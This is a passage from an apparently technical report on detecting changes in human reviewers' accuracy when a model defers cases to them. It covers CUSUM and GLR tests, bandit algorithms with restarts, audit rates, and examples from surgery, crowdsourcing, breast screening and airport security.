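A sliding window discards old answers whether or not anything has changed. A change-detection method instead keeps all the answers until a statistical test indicates that the reviewer's accuracy has changed, then starts again with new ones. While the reviewer's accuracy is stable, the estimate of it becomes steadily more precise. The method's main weakness is that the test can raise a false alarm or take too long to detect a real change.

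### False alarms and delay

Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) traces it to factory quality control in the 1920s and 1930s. The average run length is the expected number of answers before an alarm if accuracy never changes. The false-alarm rate is roughly its inverse, so an average run length of 1,000 means about one false alarm per 1,000 answers. The detection delay is the number of answers between a real change and the alarm. A more sensitive test shortens both the delay and the average run length.

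### Page's CUSUM

The standard test is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954. Suppose a reviewer is right 90% of the time and the operator wants to detect a fall to 70%. An error has a probability of 10% before the fall and 30% after it, so each error is three times as likely if the fall has happened. A correct answer is only 7/9 as likely. Taking logarithms turns these ratios into scores that one can add up:

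- an error scores ln(0.30/0.10) = +1.10;
- a correct answer scores ln(0.70/0.90) = −0.25.

The CUSUM is a running total W that never goes below zero:

W(n) = max(0, W(n − 1) + score of answer n).

The alarm sounds when W exceeds a threshold, here ln(1,000), or about 6.9. If W starts at zero, seven errors in a row set off the alarm. It takes more than four correct answers to cancel one error.

The floor at zero keeps a good record from hiding a later decline. At 90% accuracy, the scores average −0.116, so without the floor the total would be about −116 after 1,000 cases. If the reviewer's accuracy then fell to 70%, the total would take about 750 more cases to return to zero. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, call this building up credit. They simulated surgeons with an expected death rate of 10% and inserted six deaths in a row at patients 94 to 99. By patient 100, every CUSUM chart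 was above its limit, compared with 32% of charts that simply accumulated the difference between expected and observed deaths.

After a fall to 70%, the scores average 0.3 × 1.10 − 0.7 × 0.25, or about 0.154, so the total takes about 6.9/0.154 = 45 answers to reach the threshold. In the running example, where the model is right 80% of the time, a delay of 45 cases causes between four and five extra errors. Smaller falls take far longer to detect. For a fall from 90% to 85%, the scores are +0.41 and −0.06, their average after the fall is 0.012, and the delay is about 565 answers.

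The threshold of ln(1,000) guarantees an average run length of at least 1,000. *E-detectors* (2022) contains a short proof for a general class of tests. For CUSUM, the proof uses a sum with one term for every possible starting point of the change. Each term is the product of the likelihood ratios of all answers from that point on. If nothing has changed, the sum grows by one per answer on average, so its expected value at the alarm equals the expected number of answers up to the alarm. One of the terms is the product whose logarithm is the CUSUM total, so the sum is at least 1,000 when the alarm sounds. The expected number of answers is therefore also at least 1,000.

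The guarantee is only a lower bound, and the actual average run length in this example is roughly 15,000. A threshold of about 4.2 would reduce it to 1,000 and cut the delay to about 25 answers. Halme and Koivunen note that finding the exact threshold usually requires simulation.

Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that no test can do much better when false alarms must be very rare. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, describes the criterion he used: the worst expected delay over all possible change times, among tests with an average run length of at least γ. As γ grows, this delay is at least about

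ln(γ)/I,

where I is the average score per answer after the change, 0.154 here. Statisticians call I the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two levels. Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore adds about 15 answers to the delay. The bound describes only the leading term for large γ, which is why a delay of 25 at γ = 1,000 doesn't contradict it. Moustakides later proved that CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay at every γ, provided that the operator knows both levels.

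### If the new level is unknown

Nobody knows in advance how far a reviewer's accuracy will fall. A CUSUM designed for a fall to 70% has a positive average score only if accuracy drops below about 81%. At 85%, the total tends to drift back to zero, and an alarm depends on a chance run of errors. This design is reasonable if the model is right 80% of the time, because a fall to 85% wouldn't change the deferral decision.

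Detection also takes longer when the reviewer's old accuracy is uncertain. Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, prove that the bound must then use the smallest divergence between the new accuracy and any old accuracy the operator considers possible. If the operator knows only that the reviewer used to be right at least 85% of the time, then by this bound a fall to 70% takes about 96 answers to detect, instead of 45.

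The generalised likelihood ratio test, or GLR, estimates both levels from the record. Besson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits*, give a version for right and wrong answers. For every way of splitting the n answers into an earlier part of length s and a later part, it calculates

s · kl(earlier accuracy, overall accuracy) + (n − s) · kl(later accuracy, overall accuracy),

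where kl(x, y) = x ln(x/y) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − y)). The alarm sounds if the largest of these values reaches a threshold, for which Besson and colleagues recommend ln(n^(3/2)/δ) in practice. A somewhat higher threshold provably keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below δ. With δ = 1%, the recommended threshold and 1,000 answers at 90%, a fall to 70% takes about 115 answers to detect. This is longer than CUSUM's 45, partly because the test knows neither level and partly because it tolerates fewer false alarms. It also has to re-examine every possible split after each answer, although Besson and colleagues found that checking only some of them made little difference.

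Bayesian methods assign a probability to each possible time of change. In the version that Albert Shiryaev analysed in the 1960s, a change has the same small chance of occurring before each case. In the example, every error triples the odds that the fall has already happened, and every correct answer multiplies them by 7/9. If the alarm sounds when the probability of a change reaches 95%, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, as long as the assumed rate of change is right. Halme and Koivunen compared this test with CUSUM in a simulation with equal average run lengths. CUSUM had the shorter delay in its worst case, a change at the start, while Shiryaev's test reacted faster to later changes.

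Bayesian online changepoint detection, which Ryan Adams and David MacKay proposed in 2007, doesn't require the new accuracy level to be known in advance, as Shiryaev's test still does. For each possible number of cases since the last change, it stores a probability and a count of right and wrong answers. If 35 of the last 50 answers were correct, the hypothesis that the change came 50 cases ago predicts a correct next answer with a probability of about 69%. Hypotheses that predict well gain probability and the others lose it. Averaging over them gives a current estimate of the reviewer's accuracy, so the system can adapt without waiting for an alarm.

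### Monitoring surgeons

Hospitals have used these methods to monitor people for decades. According to *Cumulative risk adjusted mortality chart for detecting changes in death rate*, Marc de Leval and colleagues concluded that a CUSUM would have given earlier warning of an unacceptable number of deaths in a series of heart operations on newborns.

A plain CUSUM can signal a decline in performance when cases have only become harder. In *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000) solved this by making each score depend on the patient's risk. Let p be the estimated probability that a patient dies under normal performance, and R the factor by which a decline would multiply the odds of death. A death scores ln(R/(1 − p + Rp)) and a survival scores −ln(1 − p + Rp). With R = 2, the death of a patient whose risk is 2.5% adds 0.67,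 while the death of a high-risk patient adds as little as 0.26.

Steiner and colleagues applied the method to records of 6,994 heart operations at one British centre between 1992 and 1998. They used the first two years of data to estimate patients' risks and ran the charts on the remaining five. Estimated risks ranged from 2.5% to 86%. On the unadjusted charts, trainee surgeons appeared to improve markedly by March 1995, and one experienced surgeon appeared to have a rising death rate by the end of 1994. Both signals disappeared after adjustment for patients' risks, because the trainees had been given easy cases and the experienced surgeon had been treating sicker patients.

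The alarm threshold was 4.5, which gave an average run length of about 9,600 patients before a false alarm, or more than nine years of operations at that centre. The guaranteed minimum for that threshold is only 90 patients. If the odds of death doubled, the alarm would come after 215 patients on average. A chart that added up observed minus expected deaths, with the same average run length before a false alarm, would take 485.

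The same adjustment works for deferral. The shift towards videos described earlier raises the overall error rate from 9% to 15% for the moderator who is right on 95% of text posts and 75% of videos. An unadjusted CUSUM that looks for a doubling of the odds of error would raise a false alarm after about 390 posts at the threshold of 6.9. With adjusted scores, an error adds 0.64 on a text post and 0.47 on a video, and the average score is negative for both types, whatever the share of videos.

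The adjustment depends on accurate estimates of difficulty. Steiner and colleagues note that surgeons can inflate subjective risk factors, and that an alarm may reflect a risk missing from the risk model or a fault elsewhere in the team. They therefore want an independent assessor to examine the cases behind an alarm. In deferral, developers might use the model's confidence to measure difficulty, but retraining the model would then change the reviewer's baseline.

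Trainees pose another problem, because they should be improving. *Development of a Charting Method to Monitor the Individual Performance of Surgeons* compares two kinds of CUSUM chart for surgeons early in their careers. One surgeon's operating times stayed within the limits on a classical chart adjusted for case mix, but crossed the limit on the alternative "performance" chart four times, at operations 52, 70, 124 and 134. The choice of chart can therefore affect whether a beginner appears to have declined.

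Small changes remain hard to detect. In another simulation by Steiner and Woodall, the death rate rose from 10% to 12.5% after the 100th patient. A hundred patients later, only 12% of CUSUM charts were above the limit.

### Restarting a bandit after an alarm

A bandit algorithm can run one of these tests on each arm and discard old evidence when an alarm sounds. CUSUM-UCB averages an arm's first answers, tests whether later answers drift away from that average, and resets only that arm after an alarm. M-UCB compares the two halves of an arm's latest w answers and resets every arm after an alarm. GLR-klUCB, by Besson and colleagues, uses the GLR test and can reset either the one arm or all of them. Between alarms it follows klUCB, a variant of UCB suited to yes-or-no outcomes.

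All three also use every arm regularly, even one that looks worse, so that they can detect recoveries. This practice is called forced sampling. A CUSUM needs about 59 answers to detect a recovery from 70% to 90% accuracy. If the system defers only one case in ten, collecting those answers takes about 590 cases.

The table uses K for the number of arms, Υ for the number of changes and V for their total size. It leaves out constants.

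| Algorithm | What it must know in advance | Growth of dynamic regret |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM-UCB | number of changes and smallest change | √(K · Υ · T · log T) |
| M-UCB | number of changes and smallest change | √(K · Υ · T · log T) |
| GLR-klUCB | neither | √(K · Υ · T · log T) |
| AdSwitch | neither | √(K · Υ · T · log T) |
| MASTER | neither, nor V | (K · V)^(1/3) · T^(2/3), up to logarithms |

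The proof for GLR-klUCB first shows that, with high probability, the algorithm raises no false alarms and detects every change within a limited delay. The regret then comes from forced sampling, the delays, and ordinary learning between changes. Forced sampling in a share α of cases adds at most αT to the regret. Each delay adds on the order of K · log(T)/(α · Δ²), where Δ is the size of the change, because answers arrive more slowly when α is small. Setting α to about √(K · Υ · log(T)/T) balances these two terms and gives the rate in the table, multiplied by 1/Δ². GLR-klUCB doesn't require Υ as an input, because it increases α after each alarm. The bounds for CUSUM-UCB and M-UCB depend on Δ in the same way. Besson and colleagues report mistakes in the published proof for CUSUM-UCB.

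The guarantee for GLR-klUCB also requires more than √(T · K · log T)/Δ² cases between changes. In the running example, that is over 10,000 cases, longer than the whole sequence. M-UCB's test, as *Diminishing Exploration* (2024) describes it, compares the number of correct answers in the two halves of a window. In the same example, with a window of 800 and the recommended threshold, the halves must differ by 89 correct answers out of 400 for the test to detect a change. A 20-point fall produces a difference of about 80 at most, so the test would usually miss it.

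Besson and colleagues compared the methods in simulations of 20,000 rounds. The first two columns show regret on problems with three arms and four moments of change. The last two show average regret on randomly generated problems with five arms, first with the standard amount of forced sampling and then with a tenth of that amount.

| Algorithm | One arm changes at a time | All arms change together | Random problems | Random problems, a tenth of the forced sampling |
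|---|---|---|---|---|
| klUCB, no forgetting | 998 | 541 | 515 | 515 |
| Sliding window | 465 | 457 | 826 | 826 |
| M-UCB, window of 800 | 623 | 1,237 | 1,070 | 415 |
| CUSUM-UCB, smallest change 0.05 | 752 | 534 | 973 | 347 |
| GLR-klUCB, all arms reset | 460 | 443 | 611 | 252 |

GLR-klUCB did about as well as the sliding window on the first two problems, although the window's length had been set using the true number of changes. On the first problem, which had four changes, CUSUM-UCB restarted 11 times and M-UCB fewer than twice. On the random problems, the algorithm that never discards old data beat all the others until Besson and colleagues cut the forced sampling. They suggest that the best arm never changed in some of these problems, so looking for changes did not help.

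### If the number of changes is unknown

AdSwitch, by Peter Auer and colleagues, stops using arms that look worse, except to test them. For each test, it randomly picks a size of change Δ to look for, then uses the arm about 1/Δ² times in a row, which is enough to reveal a change of that size. It picks each size with a probability proportional to Δ, so it waits a time proportional to 1/Δ before testing for a change of size Δ. It loses about Δ per case while it waits, so the total loss from a missed change is about the same whatever its size. The algorithm also tests more often after each detected change. Adding up the losses gives the rate in the table without the factor 1/Δ².

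AdSwitch explores heavily and requires a lot of computation. In a 5,000-round version of the first problem, a simplified AdSwitch had a regret of 1,339, compared with 199 for GLR-klUCB and 270 for klUCB. The full test needs so many comparisons that total computation grows with the fourth power of the number of rounds.

MASTER, by Chen-Yu Wei and Haipeng Luo, starts fresh copies of an ordinary bandit algorithm, such as UCB, at random times and runs them for different lengths, with short runs interrupting long ones. With unlimited feedback, a block of 1,024 cases would contain on average about eight fresh runs of 16 cases, four of 64 and two of 256. Li and Li adapt this schedule to limited feedback. MASTER restarts everything if a fresh copy's rewards are clearly higher than the older copies' optimistic estimates, or if the rewards fall clearly short of those estimates.

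The proof relies on matching the length of a run to the size of the change. A short run is enough to detect a large change, which causes heavy losses if missed. Smaller changes need longer runs, but they add little loss per case in the meantime. The random schedule makes it likely that a run of suitable length starts before the loss becomes too large. In deferral, each new run would send some cases to a reviewer whom the system had stopped consulting.

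### Watching many reviewers at once

Suppose a platform runs a separate CUSUM on each of 200 reviewers, and each reviewer answers one case per round. At a threshold of ln(1,000), the guarantee limits false alarms across the team only to an average of one every five rounds. The actual average run length is roughly 15,000, which gives about one every 75 rounds. Raising the threshold to ln(200,000), about 12.2, guarantees an average of at least 1,000 rounds between false alarms across the team. The delay in detecting a fall in a reviewer's accuracy from 90% to 70% then grows from 45 to about 80 of that reviewer's cases.

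A manager who has to follow up every alarm may care more about the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of alarms that are false. Halme and Koivunen explain that Shiryaev's test can control this rate with the same threshold for every reviewer. If the alarm sounds when the probability of a change reaches 95%, at most 5% of alarms are false on average, provided the assumed rate of change is right. Controlling the rate for every possible pattern of changes is much harder, because if no reviewer ever changed, the chance of even one false alarm over an unlimited period would have to stay below 5%. Methods that achieve this raise their thresholds over time, so they react slowly to late changes.

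Pooling reviewers' scores helps when many reviewers change together, for instance after a confusing new guideline. If 20 reviewers all fall from 90% to 85% accuracy, separate charts take about 565 rounds to detect the drop, while a single CUSUM that sums all their scores takes about 28. A shared decline could also mean that the cases have become harder, so the scores need the same adjustment for difficulty.

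If the platform can test only one reviewer at a time, it can use a scanning rule by Vladimir Dragalin to choose whom to test. It keeps testing the same reviewer until the CUSUM total reaches the threshold or returns to zero, and then moves on to the next. A reviewer gets a second test only if the first answer is wrong. Halme and Koivunen report that this rule is asymptotically optimal, meaning its delay approaches the shortest possible as false alarms become rarer.

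### Gradual drift

These tests assume that accuracy jumps from one level to another. A tired reviewer may instead lose a little accuracy with every case, so there is no single change point to detect.

A CUSUM can still detect a gradual decline because its baseline stays fixed. If accuracy falls steadily from 90% by ten percentage points per 1,000 cases, the alarm is likely to sound roughly 800 to 900 cases after the decline begins, when accuracy is a little above 81%. A test that compares recent answers with slightly older ones does much worse. The two halves of M-UCB's 800-answer window would differ by only four percentage points, or 16 correct answers, but the alarm requires a difference of 89. Steiner and colleagues warn that surgical charts can also miss small, gradual changes if they keep re-estimating normal performance from a growing record.

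The regret guarantees differ in the same way. If a reviewer's accuracy falls gradually by 20 points over 10,000 cases, almost every case counts as a change. A bound based on the number of changes is then larger than the number of cases, so it is uninformative. MASTER's rate depends instead on the total size of the changes, which is 0.2, and comes to about 340 errors before constants and logarithms. Restarting still suits gradual drift poorly, because the new estimate starts to go out of date as soon as the system has gathered it, whereas discounting removes old evidence continuously.

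## How often should reviewers be tested on cases the model would keep?

In the running example, incomplete learning led a greedy policy to make 800 extra errors after the reviewer had recovered. Audits prevent this by giving the reviewer some cases that the model would otherwise keep. But audits take up the reviewer's time and can cause errors, so the operator has to decide how many to run, on which cases, and how to use the answers.

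### Live audits, shadow audits and planted cases

In a live audit, the reviewer's answer replaces the model's. The exploration step in Dang and colleagues' algorithm does this: when it randomly selects a reviewer, that reviewer decides the case. A live audit measures reviewers under ordinary working conditions because their answers count, but it also causes errors if the reviewer is currently less accurate than the model.

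In a shadow audit, the reviewer answers the case but the model's answer stands. The audit doesn't make any decision worse, but it takes as much of the reviewer's time as a deferred case. Reviewers who know their answers won't be used may take less care, and the audit would then underestimate their accuracy.

A planted case is a case the operator already knows the correct answer to and puts in the reviewer's queue alongside real work. The operator can score the reviewer's answer immediately, whereas live and shadow audits are useful only if the correct answer becomes known in some other way.

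| Type of audit | Errors it causes | Reviewer's time | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live | 1 per 10 audits if the reviewer is 10 points worse | one answer | accuracy on real cases when the answer counts |
| Shadow | none | one answer that nobody uses | accuracy on real cases, perhaps with less care |
| Planted | none | one answer, plus someone's work to prepare the case | accuracy on the planted cases, if the reviewer doesn't recognise them |

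### The best audit rate

Suppose the reviewer is less accurate than the model by 0.10 for K cases and more accurate by 0.10 afterwards. The system has stopped deferring, except for live audits on a random share e of cases. During the first K cases, these audits cause about 0.10eK extra errors. After the recovery, the system needs n audited answers to detect it, and collecting them takes n/e cases. The model decides most of those cases although the reviewer would do better, which adds about 0.10n/e errors. The total is

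0.10 · (eK + n/e).

Setting the derivative with respect to e to zero gives

e = √(n/K),

and the total is then 0.20 · √(nK), half of it before the recovery and half after.

A CUSUM needs about 60 answers to detect a rise from 70% to 90%. With n = 60 and a dip lasting K = 1,000 cases, the best audit rate is about 24%, which leads to about 49 errors in total, compared with 800 without audits. If the dip lasts 10,000 cases, the best rate is about 8% and the total is about 155 errors. The table shows total errors at other audit rates.

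| Audit rate | Errors, dip of 1,000 cases | Errors, dip of 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 601 | 610 |
| 5% | 125 | 170 |
| 10% | 70 | 160 |
| 24% | 49 | 265 |
| 50% | 62 | 512 |

Auditing too little is the worse mistake for the short dip, and auditing too much is nearly as bad for the long one. A 10% audit rate does fairly well for both.

An operator who can't guess K can set the rate to √(n/s), where s is the number of cases since the system stopped deferring, so that the rate falls over time. This causes about 69 errors for the short dip and 230 for the long one, 40% to 50% more than the best fixed rate. If the reviewer doesn't recover within 100,000 cases, the falling rate causes about 480 errors, compared with 1,000 for a fixed rate of 10%. The falling rate resets each time the system stops deferring, unlike the exploration rate in Dang and colleagues' theorem.

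Halving the accuracy gap would leave the total number of errors about the same. If the reviewer were 5 points worse and then 5 points better, detecting the recovery would take roughly four times as many answers. The best testing rate would double to about 49%, but each wrong choice would add half as many errors on average, so the total would still be about 49 errors.

If the gaps before and after the recovery differ, the best rate is √(n · g/(K · l)), where l is the loss from each audit before the recovery and g is the gain from each deferral after it. The same formula applies to shadow audits, with l as the value of the reviewer's time for each answer. If that time is worth 0.02 errors, the best rate for the short dip is about 55%, and the total is equivalent to about 23 errors.

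### Choosing which cases to audit

Uniform audits pick kept cases at random, including many where the model is so much better that no plausible improvement in the reviewer's accuracy would change the decision. Audits near the deferral boundary, where the model and the reviewer are almost equally accurate, cause fewer extra errors. If the reviewer is 2 points worse than the model, 100 live audits cause two extra errors on average, compared with 15 if the reviewer is 15 points worse. A small improvement near the boundary is also enough to make deferral the better choice. The operator still needs some audits elsewhere, because a reviewer may improve sharply on a kind of case that used to be far from the boundary.

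Targeted audits overrepresent some cases, and the importance weighting described earlier corrects for this. Suppose the model keeps 1,000 cases, 200 of them near the boundary:

| Kept cases | Audit rate | Audits | Reviewer right | Weight per audit | Weighted right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 near the boundary | 40% | 80 | 60 | 2.5 | 150 |
| 800 others | 5% | 40 | 36 | 20 | 720 |

The reviewer got 96 of the 120 audited cases right, or 80%. Weighting the results gives 870 out of 1,000, or 87%, which is the better estimate of how the reviewer would do on all the kept cases. The weighting makes this overall estimate noisier, with a standard error of about 3.9 percentage points, compared with about 3 for 120 uniform audits. But near the boundary, where the decision is close, targeting cuts the standard error from about 9 points to 5.

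The weights are valid only if the choice of cases does not depend on the reviewer's answers. Baudry, Boyer and Rebeschini (2025), in *Linear contextual bandits with paid observations*, state this as a condition of their model. A supervisor who adds cases to the audit because the reviewer's answer looked odd would violate this condition.

An operator can also aim audits at the reviewers whose estimates are oldest. Suppose there are 20 reviewers, each right about 90% of the time, and a budget of 100 audits a week. Splitting the audits evenly gives each reviewer five a week, and the resulting weekly estimates have a standard error of about 13 points, too large to be of much use. Giving 50 audits to each of the two reviewers with the oldest estimates reduces the error to about 4 points, but each reviewer is then audited only once every ten weeks. The bonus in D-UCB has a similar effect because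 it grows when a reviewer hasn't been tested recently.

### Paying for observations

In bandits with paid observations, the learner chooses one arm to play and, separately, which arms to observe, at a price c for each. Yevgeny Seldin and colleagues introduced the problem in *Prediction with Limited Advice and Multiarmed Bandits with Paid Observations* (2014). It matches a shadow audit, in which the model decides the case and the system pays to see how the reviewer would have done. With N arms and T rounds, their algorithm's regret, including the payments, is at most of order

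(c · N · ln N)^(1/3) · T^(2/3) + √(T · ln N).

They also prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors.

A rough calculation explains the T^(2/3). Observing a share e of rounds adds ceT to the loss. Because the system bases its estimates on only those rounds, wrong choices add a loss of order √(T/e). The two losses balance when e is about 1/(c^(2/3) · T^(1/3)), for a total of order c^(1/3) · T^(2/3). At c = 0.05, ignoring constants, this means observing about 34% of 10,000 cases or 7% of a million. The bound is on static regret, so it doesn't ensure that the system follows a dip in reviewer accuracy.

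Tsuchiya and Ito, in *A Simple and Adaptive Learning Rate for FTRL in Online Learning* (2024), found that the observation rate plays the same role in their analysis as forced exploration. Choosing how often to audit is therefore much the same mathematical problem whether audits take reviewer time or cause errors.

Baudry and colleagues extend paid observations to cases with features. Their two algorithms keep the T^(2/3) regret rate if accuracy changes arbitrarily, but if it stays fixed, regret grows only with the logarithm of T or a power of that logarithm. A system with stable reviewers can therefore audit them very rarely and still be protected if their accuracy changes. One algorithm uses a single observation rate for all kinds of case, and its guarantee for stable reviewers weakens if some kind of case is rare. The other sets the rate separately for each arm and kind of case, which avoids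 that problem but adds logarithmic factors to its guarantee. Both algorithms require the frequency of each kind of case as an input and assume that it doesn't change.

These results assign each observation a penalty in the same units as errors. *Confidence-Budget Matching for Sequential Budgeted Learning* (2021), by Yonathan Efroni and colleagues, argues that the two often cannot be put in the same units and that a fixed limit on observations is more natural. A hospital may know how many hours its radiologists can spare for audits but not how many missed cancers an hour is worth.

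Li and Li combine a fixed limit with drift. In their model, the system observes only the arm it plays, so it can test a reviewer only by letting the reviewer decide, as in a live audit. Because their regret rate has a cube root, halving the regret takes eight times as many observations, compared with four times as many in a stable environment.

The timing of the observations matters too. Li and Li show that either spreading them evenly over time or concentrating them in a few periods leads to high regret. Their algorithm, HYQUE, uses MASTER's random schedule of short and long runs and opens each run with a burst of observations. These bursts use about half the budget, and HYQUE adds more observations whenever the total falls behind a steady pace. With 2,500 observations in 10,000 rounds, HYQUE is unlikely to go more than 200 rounds without one. Its guarantee requires a budget that grows faster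 than T^(3/4), where T is the number of rounds. For 10,000 rounds, T^(3/4) is 1,000 observations, ignoring constants.

### Gold questions in crowdsourcing

Companies that pay online workers to label data often plant gold questions, whose answers they already know, and dismiss workers who get too many wrong. Bragg, Mausam and Weld (2016), in *Optimal Testing for Crowd Workers*, report that 10% to 30% of questions are typically gold and that employers choose the figure mostly by instinct. Three research teams with the same kind of task had used 13%, 20% and 30%, and required minimum accuracies of 67%, 80% and 85%, respectively.

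Bragg and colleagues instead use a program that chooses after each answer whether to give the worker a test question, give them a work question, or dismiss them. They assume that a worker is either skilful or unskilful and that a diligent worker may start guessing at any point. The program keeps a probability for each possibility and updates it after every test.

In a simplified example, a worker answers yes-or-no questions with 90% accuracy but has a 1% chance per question of lapsing into guesses. Six questions after the last test, the chance that the worker has lapsed is about 6%. A correct test answer lowers it to 3%, while a wrong one raises it to 24% and a second wrong one to 61%. If a correct work answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, which suits a requester who wants at least 75% accuracy, another work question loses points on average once the chance of a lapse exceeds about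 38%. One error is therefore a reason to test again, and two are roughly enough to dismiss the worker.

The program learned a similar pattern in simulations. It tested new workers several times, then made about one in every six questions a test, and added more tests after an error. If workers never lapsed, it was best to do all the testing at the start.

Bragg and colleagues also replayed real workers' answers from a task that involved matching names in a text to Wikipedia entries. They compared the program with a policy that gave each worker seven tests at the start and dismissed anyone who made more than one error.

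| Dataset | Reward, adaptive tests | Reward, tests at the start | Accuracy, adaptive | Accuracy, start only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinWiki | 1,018 | 482 | 90.8% | 87.5% |
| Rajpal | 1,215 | 903 | 87.7% | 86.8% |
| LinTag | −440 | −1,251 | 79.6% | 78.4% |

The 111% gain on LinWiki came largely from dismissing inaccurate workers who would otherwise have answered many questions. We can learn little about drift from the real data, which lacked time stamps. Bragg and colleagues shuffled each worker's answers and set the chance of a lapse to zero, so only the simulations included workers whose accuracy declined. The program never has to detect a recovery, because it doesn't test workers after dismissing them. A hospital that stops sending scans to a radiologist still employs the radiologist, so it also needs to test whether the radiologist's accuracy has recovered.

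### Test sets in breast screening

All breast-screening readers in the UK must take part in PERFORMS (Personal Performance in Mammographic Screening), which issues sets of 60 cases twice a year (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023, *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening*). The organisers collect difficult cases from screening centres, have expert radiologists review them, and give readers immediate feedback. Readers know that they are taking a test, whereas gold questions are disguised as ordinary work.

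Test sets address the shortage of positive cases. *Look how far we have come* puts the cancer rate in high-income countries at roughly 8 to 15 per 1,000 women screened, and explains that clinical records can take several years to show how well one reader performs. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) examined ten PERFORMS sets with 318 cancerous breasts, or about 32 per set. A reader would have to examine 2,000 to 4,000 women in ordinary screening to see that many. Random audits of kept cases would find even fewer cancers per case if the model kept mainly women it rated as healthy.

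Even so, 32 cancers are too few to detect small changes. By the counting formula used earlier, comparing two sets can reveal a fall from 90% sensitivity only if the fall is about 15 points or more. Detecting the 2.7-point change measured in Norway would take about 1,100 cancers on each side of the comparison, or about 17 years of PERFORMS sets. Such tests can identify a reader who is much worse than colleagues, but they can't track how a reader's accuracy changes as they tire over an afternoon.

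The scores are also poor estimates of accuracy on ordinary cases. Across 1,258 readers, Taib and colleagues found average sensitivity of 87.5% and average specificity of 79.2%, which means the readers raised false alarms on about 21% of healthy breasts. Readers in the English trial described earlier recalled fewer than 5% of women. A deferral rule that used 79.2% as the reader's accuracy on healthy women would rely far too much on the model.

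The sets are more useful for comparing readers with a model on identical cases. On the same sets, a commercial AI system reached 88.7% sensitivity and 87.4% specificity at the threshold recommended by its developer, Lunit. Lunit funded the study but took no part in producing it. The comparison covers only difficult cases, so the gap between readers and the model could be quite different on routine mammograms.

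PERFORMS scores predict real screening results to some extent. *Relationship Between Mammography Readers Real-life Performance and Performance in a Test set* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2020) studied 452 readers and found that those whose test scores marked them as outliers detected 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women in real screening, compared with 7.9 for the other readers. The difference was statistically significant, but it is small enough that a test score alone would be a weak basis for removing someone from the rota. The official English guidance, *Breast screening*, requires a yearly comparison of test results with readers' real-life data.

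A test with feedback may also change the accuracy it is meant to measure. *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection* followed 41 readers around the year of their first test set. Readers with higher sensitivity on the test tended to improve their real detection rate more, with a correlation of 0.69. This doesn't prove that the test caused the improvement, but an operator should expect reviewers to learn from audits that come with the correct answers.

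### Planted threats at airports

The most direct equivalent of a hidden audit is threat image projection in airport security, which adds pre-recorded X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs to scans of real luggage and records whether the security officer notices. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that officers at one European airport caught 88% of the planted threats. Under an EU rule, officers at many airports who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

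Officers may recognise some of the fakes. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 officers rate 600 of these images. After correcting for the sampling, they found that 34% showed an implausible scenario or contained a visible flaw, such as a gun that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those inside bags. The raters had an hour of instruction on what to look for, so officers at work would probably notice fewer flaws. If officers caught every flawed image because of its flaws, their hit rate on the realistic ones would be about 82% instead of 88%.

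Reviewers who recognise planted cases can look more accurate than they are, and changes in their accuracy look smaller. If a reviewer recognises 20% of planted cases and always answers those correctly, a true accuracy of 76% appears as 81%, which would be enough to be given cases over a model that is right 80% of the time. A recovery from 70% to 90% appears as a rise from 76% to 92%, so detecting it takes more answers. Bragg and colleagues describe workers who deliberately exploited such tests by identifying all the gold questions and building bots that answered those correctly and guessed on the rest. Live and shadow audits use real cases, which are harder to recognise as tests, although an easy case may still stand out in a queue of hard ones.

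Planted cases also make threats seem more common than they are. Riz à Porta and colleagues explain that people detect fewer threats when threats are rare, because they become less inclined to report one. Frequent fakes counteract this, which is one reason airports use them. The measured hit rate is therefore fair for officers who see frequent fakes, but it may overstate how well the same officers would do without them. The hit rate also ignores false alarms, so an officer can raise it just by flagging bags more readily.

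### Giving someone the worse decision-maker in order to learn

The best audit rate minimises total errors without regard to who suffers them. In the dip of 1,000 cases, live audits at a rate of 24% send about 240 people's cases to a reviewer known to be less accurate than the model, and about 24 of those people receive a wrong answer as a result. The benefit goes to people whose cases arrive after the recovery. This may be acceptable for social media posts if users can appeal, but a patient having a scan could reasonably object to a higher risk of a missed cancer for the sake of future patients.

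A common justification for assigning patients at random in clinical trials is equipoise, meaning that experts are uncertain which treatment is better. By that standard, live audits are easiest to defend near the deferral boundary, or when the evidence about a reviewer is so old that the reviewer may well have recovered. They are hardest to defend just after a detector has shown that the reviewer is worse. The falling audit rate derived above is highest at that time, so a schedule that keeps total errors low can be the wrong one for patients.

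Shadow audits avoid the extra risk, but if a radiologist sees a tumour on a scan that the model has cleared, recording the answer and doing nothing would be hard to justify. The hospital could send disagreements to a third reader, which protects the patient but takes more staff time. If the model is right 80% of the time and the radiologist 70%, and their errors on yes-or-no decisions are independent, they disagree on 38% of audited cases.

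## What changes when accuracy depends on how many cases the reviewer gets?

Auditing a reviewer measures their accuracy but can also change it, because each audited case gives them practice and adds to their workload. Ordinary deferral has the same effects on a larger scale. A trainee remains a beginner if the system rarely consults them, and a radiologist who is already tired gets more tired with each added case. Most regret bounds for deferral assume that the number of cases a reviewer gets doesn't affect their accuracy.

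### Rested and restless arms

In *Stochastic Rising Bandits*, Metelli, Trovò and colleagues (2022) write an arm's expected reward as μ(t, n), where t is the current round and n is how many times the algorithm has chosen the arm. A rested arm's reward depends only on n, so it stays the same while the arm isn't chosen. A restless arm's reward depends only on t, so it changes whether or not the arm is chosen. An arm is rising if its expected reward never falls, and rotting if it never rises.

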